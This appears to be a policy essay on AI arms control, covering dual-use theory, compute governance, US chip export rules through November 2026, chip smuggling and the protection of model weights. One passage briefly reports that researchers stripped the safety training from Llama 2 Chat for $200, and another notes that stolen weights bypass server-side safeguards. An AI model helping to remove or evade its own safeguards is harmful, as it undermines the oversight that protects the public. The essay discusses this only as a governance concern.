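Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on every technology that states have used as a weapon or a weapon platform in the modern era. They counted 24 technologies, which produced 29 episodes because some changed category over time. By their own coding, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

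Five episodes fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Among these, states reached an agreement only on biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification protocol.

The best evidence comes from technologies that changed category. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked for extensive inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles had moved into silos and space rockets had grown larger. American intelligence could now tell them apart, so the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

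Space technology became harder to control. Early satellites had few uses, and intelligence agencies could identify their purposes, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no verification provisions. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to sabotage it, and armies and businesses both came to depend on satellites. In June 1979 the superpowers signed a treaty on missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stalling, so poor relations alone cannot explain why those talks stalled.

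The rest of the data calls for more caution, because Vaynman and Volpe scored both the technologies and the outcomes. They list no attempt to limit motor vehicles, so that case is little evidence of whether an attempt would have failed. They also give chemical and biological technology identical ratings: both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the military uses are hard to distinguish from the civilian ones. Yet they place chemistry among the cases where inspections can work and modern biology in the dead zone. Chemistry did get a treaty with intrusive inspections in 1993, after industry pressed for limits on them to protect its trade secrets. The two ratings alone cannot explain why biology did not get one. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, also points to politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

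### Why AI as a whole falls in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because its civilian and military versions work alike and are used throughout the same economy. They expect any sign of a system's military purpose to be hidden in its code. They suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities, for example by agreeing not to attack certain targets. Other states can observe an attack without inspecting the software behind it, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

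In a 2025 chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the two treat distinguishability as partly a matter of choice. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to use distinct hardware, watermarks or safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts at a premium, to avoid exclusion from lucrative markets or to get help with compliance costs.

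The missile case gives this idea some support, since the superpowers separated their missiles from their space rockets without a treaty requiring it. But they had military reasons to do so, because silos protected the missiles. Armed forces have the opposite incentive with AI, because commercial models, such as the one American forces used in Iran, are often the best available. A state that wants to hide a military programme also gains the most from making military and civilian technology hard to tell apart, so it would have the least reason to join an agreement to separate them.

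*The Manhattan Trap* applies the same two dimensions and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. That leaves open whether some part of an AI system would be easier to control.

### Classifying the parts of an AI system

Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data. Most would have fallen in the dead zone, but states had little reason to limit them anyway, so counting them would have made the theory look better supported than it was. Applying their two dimensions to the parts of an AI system therefore extends the theory beyond what they tested.

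| Part | Can an outsider tell military from civilian use? | Integration | What an outsider can find or count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | No; one chip can do both, and switching takes only new software | High | Number, type and speed |
| Large data centres | Rarely; the building is visible but the work inside is not | High | Location, size and power supply |
| Model weights | No; a new prompt or a little extra training can change the use | High | Very little; copies of the file can be anywhere |
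| Algorithms | No; the same methods train both kinds of model | Very high | Only what someone publishes or leaks |
| Deployed agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) | Sometimes, from where they run or what they do | High and rising | The effects of their actions |

All five parts fall in or near the dead zone. Large data centres come closest to falling outside it because they are industrial sites that need power, cooling and networks. But Daley observes that a single cluster may serve scientific research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Someone checking the size of one training run could learn how quickly the state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work.

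Unlike the other parts, agents can reveal their purpose through their actions. If a company's security testers and foreign spies ran the same hacking agent, outsiders could tell them apart only once one of them attacked somebody. Vaynman and Volpe's suggestion of limiting behaviour therefore suits agents better than chips or algorithms.

Governments have put most of their effort into controlling chips, even though chips look like a poor choice on this classification. They have done so because a limit on chips does not require anyone to tell military from civilian use. A supplier can refuse to sell chips to anyone in a country, and rivals who agreed to a cap could count chips regardless of what they were running. The theory explains when states can restrict a technology's military use while sparing its civilian use, but chip controls largely do not spare civilian use. A government that blocks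 chips to slow a rival's army also blocks them for that country's hospitals and universities.

### The case for controlling compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the fullest early statement of the case for governing AI through compute. They compared the inputs to AI, and the trained model that results, on four properties. Detectability is how easily outsiders can find the item, and excludability is how easily its holder can keep others from using it. Quantifiability is how easily regulators can measure it. The last property is how few suppliers there are. They gave these scores:

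| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute is highly detectable because of its scale. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Compute is also excludable, because two users cannot run the same chip at full capacity at once, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect anyone else. Algorithms are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Regulators can also count chips and measure their speed, so US export controls can set limits based on processing performance.

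A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A few governments can therefore affect the world's supply.

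These properties make compute easy to control, but they matter only if advanced AI needs a lot of it. Sastry and colleagues reported that the compute behind notable AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. They also argued that controls could leave most computing alone, because data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022 and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. Renting that much compute would have cost at least $100 million, far beyond a university laboratory's budget. A threshold this high harms open research much less than a ban on chip sales to a whole country does.

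However, some dangerous models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. The executive order therefore set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences. People can also modify an existing model cheaply, using too little compute for limits to stop them. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model, with a single chip and $200.

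Chip controls also give their targets a reason to get around them. Buyers can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or combine larger numbers of weaker ones. Over time, they can build a supply chain without American technology, which would reduce the concentration of supply that made control possible. Signs that a control is failing include restricted chips turning up where no licence allowed them, new suppliers gaining market share, and models matching a controlled capability with less compute than the threshold, which can happen even if nobody breaks the rules.

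### Chips compared with fissile material

Sastry and colleagues compared AI training with uranium enrichment, the process that turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, taken further, bomb material. Both are slow, expensive processes that need a hard-to-produce physical input and yield something people can use safely or harmfully. Strictly, a chip is more like a centrifuge than uranium, because it does the processing. Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, is still a useful comparison because inspectors have tracked it for decades.

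| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Gives off radiation that sensors can pick up | Large clusters stand out by their size and power use; a crate of chips does not |
| Concentration of supply | Between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list | A single company at some steps |
| Consumption | A reactor or a bomb uses it up | Training leaves the chip ready for the next job |
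| Amount needed | Changes slowly | Falls every year for a given level of capability |

The supply of chips is easier to control than that of nuclear technology because chip controls can concentrate on a few manufacturers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their nuclear export controls, has to watch many. Nuclear material is easier than chips to detect at borders because it emits radiation. Inspectors can also use that radiation to check a country's records against measurements of the material, which nobody can do in the same way with chips.

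A country that smuggles in enough uranium for one bomb can make one bomb, but a smuggled chip is not used up and can train or run one model after another for years. Inspectors would therefore have to keep checking where each chip is and how it is being used. However, bomb material stays usable for decades, while chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, so a ban on new sales hurts the target country more as time passes.

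The largest difference between uranium and computation is how quickly a threshold becomes outdated. The computation needed for a given capability can fall much faster than the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, which is constrained by physics. Suppose that better algorithms halve the computation needed every year, and that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, close to the price trend Sastry and colleagues reported. A model that needs 10^26 operations and costs $100 million today would need an eighth of the operations and cost about $5 million in three years, so a limit set at 10^26 operations would no longer cover it.

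Chip limits can still delay the spread of a capability and give defenders time to prepare, though they cannot keep it scarce permanently. The advances that weaken these limits also let developers with the most compute go further, so the strongest models at any time may still need huge clusters. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. A rule that counts only training compute would miss those gains.

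### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear experience. In support of the comparison, an article by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs that few actors hold, since a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium and an advanced model requires advanced chips. The nuclear record is also encouraging, because few states have acquired nuclear weapons and, as Sastry and colleagues point out, nobody has carried out an act of nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years. They give the control regime some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much it deserves, because fissile material would be difficult to make without any treaty and North Korea built weapons in spite of the regime.

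AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that people can copy technical knowledge and trained models without limit, and that companies have a commercial reason to spread their models widely. It also argues that AI's strategic value is continuous, with no event like building a first bomb that changes a state's position. The objection about copying is strong, but the claim about continuity is weaker for particular skills, as the sudden jump in results on the Zero Energy network showed.

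Nuclear inspectors take physical readings that trained experts can check against objective standards. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable method can establish in advance what harm an AI system might do, and that research on the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. Their objection applies to limits on what models can do, but has little bearing on a limit that only requires inspectors to count chips.

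RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology lay. Governments negotiated that line and adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most foolproof. This is a good answer to another objection from critics, that AI is too ambiguous to regulate because it lacks the clear line that nuclear technology has. It doesn't solve the problem of integration, because states accepted nuclear inspectors partly on the grounds that a nuclear plant reveals little about anything else. An AI data centre could reveal much more, so a government willing to negotiate may still refuse to let inspectors in.

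The analogy between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest for finished models. Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has often not been enough to build one, because the builder still needs fissile material and practical skills. Sastry and colleagues concede that published weights have no obvious nuclear parallel. Someone with moderate expertise can download them and skip the training run, the step that chip controls make difficult.

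## How to control access to chips and computing power

An export control requires anyone sending goods, software or knowledge to foreign recipients to get a government licence first. To control chips this way, a government must decide which products to list, how powerful a chip must be to need a licence, which destinations to cover and how closely sellers must check the final user. The United States has revised its rules almost every year since 2022, usually because buyers had found a way around them. Buyers also evaded its export controls during the Cold War.

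### What CoCom achieved

In 1949 the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members, which came to include Japan and most of NATO, met in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods such as computers and advanced machine tools. CoCom never had a treaty behind it, and its members dissolved it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and lets each member decide what to sell, so the United States has built its controls on China through separate deals with individual governments.

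Lind and Mastanduno (2025) draw three lessons from CoCom in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. The first is that export control lists grow. In the late 1970s the Pentagon shifted from controlling products to controlling the know-how behind them, which is much harder to classify as military or civilian. By the 1980s it was insisting on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

Their second lesson is that the target gets much of the technology anyway. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. Members also weakened the controls by requesting thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. One exception let an American company sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved Soviet missile guidance. In the best-known breach, Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling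 machines that made its submarines' propellers quieter. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, from the American Foreign Service Association, values the machines at only $17 million. Toshiba had refused to sell until it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment.

The third lesson is that controls divide allies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and honour their contracts.

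Analysts disagree about whether CoCom worked. The Pentagon's head of export controls estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions of technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within a decade. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom worked, and AFSA sees the Soviet Union's hard lobbying against CoCom as indirect evidence that it did. Lind and Mastanduno give more weight to the planned economy. Soviet managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods, so the country absorbed stolen technology badly.

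CoCom's record is less encouraging for today's controls because China absorbs foreign technology well. Allies also have more to lose, since China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whereas the Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade. However, advanced chips come from few suppliers and soon become outdated, which helps today's controls.

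### What to list, and at what threshold

| Date | Main change in US rules | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chip-making equipment going to China | Nvidia designed new chips for China that stayed under the limits |
| October 2023 | A new performance measure; licences for 43 countries and for Chinese-owned companies abroad | Chinese companies rented chips in other countries |
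| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and 24 more types of equipment | Chinese firms had already bought large amounts of this memory |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licensing worldwide | The next administration declined to enforce it |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some chip sales to China | Beijing held back most deliveries |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | China threatened countermeasures |

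The rules cover more than finished chips, because China could otherwise buy the equipment to make its own. They include chip-making equipment, design software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over many goods made abroad with American technology, and almost every chip factory uses some American equipment or software. This gives foreign companies a reason to remove American parts. Lind and Mastanduno report that after similar restrictions on satellites, American firms' share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005.

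The threshold is difficult to set because chip makers design products to fall just below it. The 2022 rule covered chips with both fast processing and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept most of the processing power. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the 2023 rule replaced the test for connection speed with one for performance density, or processing power per unit of chip area. Without a density test, a company could split a powerful chip into several small ones that each fell below the limit.

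The rules measure processing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The chip performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit operations, which gives the same TPP. A seller therefore cannot lower the chip's TPP by quoting its speed for a different kind of operation.

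Processing power is a poor guide to how well a chip runs a trained model, because the chip often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, therefore limited both processing power and memory bandwidth for chips that could go to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900.

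### Which destinations to cover

If controls cover only the rival country, buyers there can order through its neighbours. Before October 2023, chip trade had jumped in several countries that had previously bought few chips. A new rule that month extended licensing to 43 countries and to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operated. Some Chinese buyers then used shell companies, which Lind and Mastanduno say can take days to set up and years to uncover.

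President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, went furthest, requiring licences worldwide and sorting countries into three tiers. Customers could still receive 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) a year without a licence, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* equates to about 1,700 advanced chips. The rule also covered some model weights.

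The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but the replacement took 18 months. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Officials also had to clarify which older rules still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023.

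Policy on direct sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It reversed this by August, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals. In December it agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200. The conditions it set in January 2026 capped each product's shipments to China at half of its US sales and required testing by an independent American laboratory. Exporters also had to name certain remote users and show that the sales would not delay American orders. The government collected a 25 per cent tariff when the chips passed through the United States.

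Few of these Nvidia H200 chips reached China. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that by May 2026 ten companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had delivered none. The Chinese government was promoting domestic chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in American ones. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending in October, but about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s but did not explain why.

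### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in foreign data centres. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its rules because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS now restricts such rentals under an interim final rule that it released on 16 November and put into effect three days later.

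The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to certain foreign data centres. A supplier needs the licence if it knows that the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit applies to one data centre or several linked centres that share work. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications case by case.

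"Knowledge" of a prohibited use includes awareness that one is highly probable. The supplier must make inquiries and obtain the results of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The rule also covers intermediaries. As Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, a licence may be necessary if a data centre rents chips to a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one.

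Data-centre operators also need approval if they begin providing a Chinese company with more than the permitted amount, because the change counts as a transfer even if the operator did not import the chips. Operators that already exceeded the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

A separate requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Holland & Knight's summary also lists the United Arab Emirates, but the other law firms' summaries do not. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments to BIS monthly.

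BIS also says that a rule from 2023 already requires a licence when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. Under these rules, some invented cases would come out as follows:

| Data centre | Customers | Does supplying the chips need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2,000 H100s | A Chinese company rents 700 (11.1 million TPP) | No |
| Germany, 2,000 H100s | A Chinese company rents 800 (12.7 million TPP) | Yes, because it exceeds the threshold |
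| Germany, 1,000 H100s | A Chinese company rents 700 | Yes, because it uses more than half the capacity |
| Malaysia, local owner | Only Malaysian companies | Yes, because of the destination |
| Malaysia, American owner | Only Malaysian companies | No, but the exporter must report monthly |
| Malaysia, American owner | A Chinese company rents 800 | Yes, because it exceeds the threshold |
| United States | A Chinese company rents 800 | No, because nobody exported the chips |

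The new rule leaves a substantial gap. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the rule covers only foreign data centres, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in the United States.

The rule also closes a route by which Chinese companies could design their own chips and have foreign manufacturers produce them. Manufacturers now need a licence to supply certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised. Only designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain groups of favoured countries can qualify as authorised, so Israeli firms need individual approval.

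Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement, but systems that generate text, images or software are not. Even this exemption is uncertain, because the introduction to the rule gives operators of recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

A court may have to decide whether BIS has any authority to control rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS's reading of the 2023 rule also means that companies may have broken the law while following its earlier advice. BIS encourages them to report past violations, but doing so could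 expose them to penalties.

### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold of 12 million in total processing performance (TPP) is equivalent to about 758 H100s. The number is lower for newer chips; National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s would exceed the threshold.

At 16 bits, 12 million TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Over a 30-day month, or about 2.6 million seconds, the chips could perform about 1.9 × 10^24 operations if they never waited for data. Real training runs lose time while chips exchange results. At 40 per cent efficiency, an assumed but reasonable figure, the total is about 8 × 10^23. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double that.

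At that rate, training AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure model, would take only a few hours. Training GPT-4, which took on the order of 10^25 operations, would take more than a year, and a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. The threshold therefore blocks rentals for training the largest models but still allows rentals for training smaller scientific models and modifying existing models. A cluster this size could also run about a dozen copies of Kimi K3 at the 64 chips per copy that Mozilla describes.

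A company could try to stay below the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several unrelated data centres. This would work for running a trained model for customers, since different centres can process different requests. It would work less well for one large training run, because the chips would need to exchange results constantly, and linking the sites would bring them under a single limit. So the rule is better suited to restricting training than the use of trained models.

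WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low because the AI Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much without a licence, but the two numbers measure different things. The Diffusion Rule limited what a customer could receive each year, while the new threshold limits how much computing power a data centre provides to Chinese companies at any one time.

This threshold is in some tension with the January sales policy. Washington cleared ten Chinese companies to buy as many as 75,000 H200s each, nearly 100 times the number they could rent abroad without triggering a licence requirement. The testing and volume limits on direct sales might justify the difference, but American officials have a harder time inspecting or cutting off a chip inside China than one in Malaysia.

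### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Smuggling probably supplies less computing power than renting, though it attracts more attention. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rentals abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 per cent, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. If that is right, the rule targets a source more than four times as large as smuggling, but it may also push some demand into smuggling.

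Estimates of chip smuggling are uncertain because successful smugglers leave few records. Lind and Mastanduno cite journalists who traced about $1 billion of Nvidia chips smuggled into China during the first months of the second Trump administration. The Hindustan Times reports that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations, over chips they say were worth billions of dollars (*New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*). Prosecutions show that smuggling happens, but a rise in them could mean either more smuggling or better policing.

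Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, shows how hard it is to tell legal rentals from diversion. It began in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming and cloud company. Within about a year it bought roughly $2 billion of advanced Nvidia chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a summary of a New York Times investigation. American officials who visited a Malaysian subsidiary found some chips still in their boxes and suspected that others might be going to China, but had no firm proof.

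The US government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports the New York Times' finding that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary still received large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission and that an internal review found no diversion. Megaspeed denies breaking any rules. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* names Alibaba as Megaspeed's largest customer.

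Officials therefore had two concerns about Megaspeed. Alibaba might be using the chips over the internet while they stayed in Malaysia, which looked legal under the advice BIS had given at the time, or someone might have moved the chips to China, which would be smuggling. Officials cannot tell the two apart from sales records, and an inspection shows only where the chips were that day. The duty to check customers should make remote use easier to detect, but catching smuggling requires repeated inspections or a way to track the chips.

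### Whether the controls have slowed China

The clearest effect of the controls is on the amount of compute China has. Estimates of American compute range from seven to sixteen times China's, although American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese companies even without controls. Shortages have also affected developers directly, as when Z.ai delayed its releases.

Chinese chip makers have made progress but remain behind. By 2025 SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, could make 7- and 5-nanometre chips without the extreme ultraviolet machines it was barred from buying. TSMC was already making more advanced 3-nanometre chips and got far more usable chips from each batch. SMIC had stockpiled older machines after Washington announced its restrictions but before allied governments announced theirs. A shared announcement date, which CoCom could arrange, would have prevented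 some of this stockpiling.

The controls' effect on the quality of Chinese models is much harder to see. Most estimates for 2026 put these models three to eight months behind American ones, and Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025 was seven months, so the gap has not clearly widened under the controls. Critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek, whose R1 model rivalled leading American models in January 2025 despite using fewer and weaker chips. But DeepSeek trained on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 threshold, so its success is better evidence that the threshold was badly set than that limiting chips is useless.

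Chinese developers keep up despite having so much less compute, perhaps because they copy some capabilities through distillation and have had to make their training more efficient. Lind and Mastanduno suggest that scarcity may even speed up Chinese innovation. That is plausible for gains in efficiency, but methods that save compute also help American companies, which can apply them to many more chips once they learn of them.

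The controls have probably limited how many large models China can train and how many users it can serve. Chinese developers have still stayed within several months of the frontier. The gap might have closed completely without the controls, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

### Objections to the controls

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that the rule would not affect its total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. This argument is convincing while demand exceeds supply. If demand weakens, the lost sales would leave Nvidia with less money for research, and Chinese competitors could use the revenue they gain to improve their chips.

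Others object that controls encourage China to replace American technology. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 per cent to almost nothing by late 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Investors seem to expect more substitution. The day after the November rule appeared, SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9 per cent, while shares in the model developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 per cent. The hope behind the H200 decision was that selling China older chips would reduce its incentive to build its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

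Beijing's response weakens that argument. Beijing kept hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong to protect domestic chip makers, so it sought to replace American chips even when they were available. Still, years of abrupt changes in US policy had given it good reason to doubt that supplies would last, and steadier rules from the start might have led it to respond differently.

China can also retaliate by withholding rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes how China halted rare-earth exports to every country in May 2025, after the United States issued guidance against using Huawei's AI chips. The United States responded with restrictions on chip-design software and ethane, both unrelated to rare earths.

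In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by a listed firm. China responded in October with broad rare-earth controls, which covered foreign goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Under a truce that autumn, each side suspended its new measure for a year, which meant that China had forced the United States to postpone a major export control.

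The rare-earth truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*, and China has threatened countermeasures against the November rule. President Trump says the United States will have all the rare earths it needs within ten months. Even if he is right, China could use its leverage before then. New mines and processing plants would make export controls easier to sustain, so they belong in the same plan as the controls. Keeping security controls out of trade negotiations also helps, because a government that offers to relax a control in exchange for minerals teaches its rival that withholding minerals works.

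Third countries carry much of the burden. A Brazilian university that wants a few advanced chips will generally need an American licence, while an American company building a large data centre in Brazil will not. Even if BIS approves the university's request, the delay and paperwork disadvantage local research. The exemption also favours American cloud companies over local competitors. Supporters can fairly reply that American companies are easier for BIS to investigate and punish, and that the new system is narrower than the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing. However, the Diffusion Rule's annual allowance would have spared the university an application.

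The rule also relies on cooperation from the countries it burdens. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia now plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures would help inspectors. The same article reports that the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, but CoCom's pipeline dispute suggests using such threats sparingly. A small-order allowance for universities and hospitals would do little harm to security and give these governments a reason to help.

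### What would show that the controls work

A test of the controls should begin with how much advanced compute Chinese developers can use. The number of chips seized or licences refused is a poor test because it measures only the government's activity. If the November rule works, Chinese developers should have less compute by the end of 2027 than forecasters expected, and the price of renting restricted chips should rise faster for Chinese customers than for others. Chip exports to Southeast Asia should also match the power capacity of the data centres there. A sudden increase in exports to a country outside the five would suggest that buyers have found another route.

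The effect on models will take longer to appear. Existing rentals may continue until 17 February 2027, and training and testing a model takes months, so analysts will learn little from results before the middle of 2027. After that, the controls should widen the gap between Chinese and American models on private tests. American companies are also strengthening their defences against distillation, which could widen the gap too, so a wider gap alone would not show that the chip rule was responsible. Analysts could compare Chinese laboratories that relied heavily on foreign rentals with those that mainly used domestic chips. If the first group falls further behind while both have the same difficulty with distillation, the rule is probably responsible. If neither group falls further behind, or if Huawei and SMIC make up the lost compute within a year or two, the United States will have accepted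 the rule's drawbacks while delaying Chinese laboratories only a little.

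## How to control access to finished models

Chip controls make it harder for a rival to train a strong model, but they do little to protect one that already exists. A laboratory that keeps its weights private has to prevent their theft, decide who may use the model over the internet, and limit what rivals can learn from its answers. These tasks need separate measures, because a rival who cannot steal the weights can still learn from the model by asking it millions of questions, and a ban on foreign customers does not prevent theft.

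### Keeping weights from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a model that can cost more than $100 million to train. The thief also avoids many of the safeguards, because these are separate programs that run on the developer's servers and check requests and answers.

The usual yardstick for defences comes from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, explains. They then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a laboratory could probably stop:

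| Security level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who look for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

Because the levels are defined by the attackers a laboratory can withstand, a laboratory can drop a level without changing its defences. If AI models let ordinary criminals do what only specialists could do before, defences that once met level 3 may no longer meet that level.

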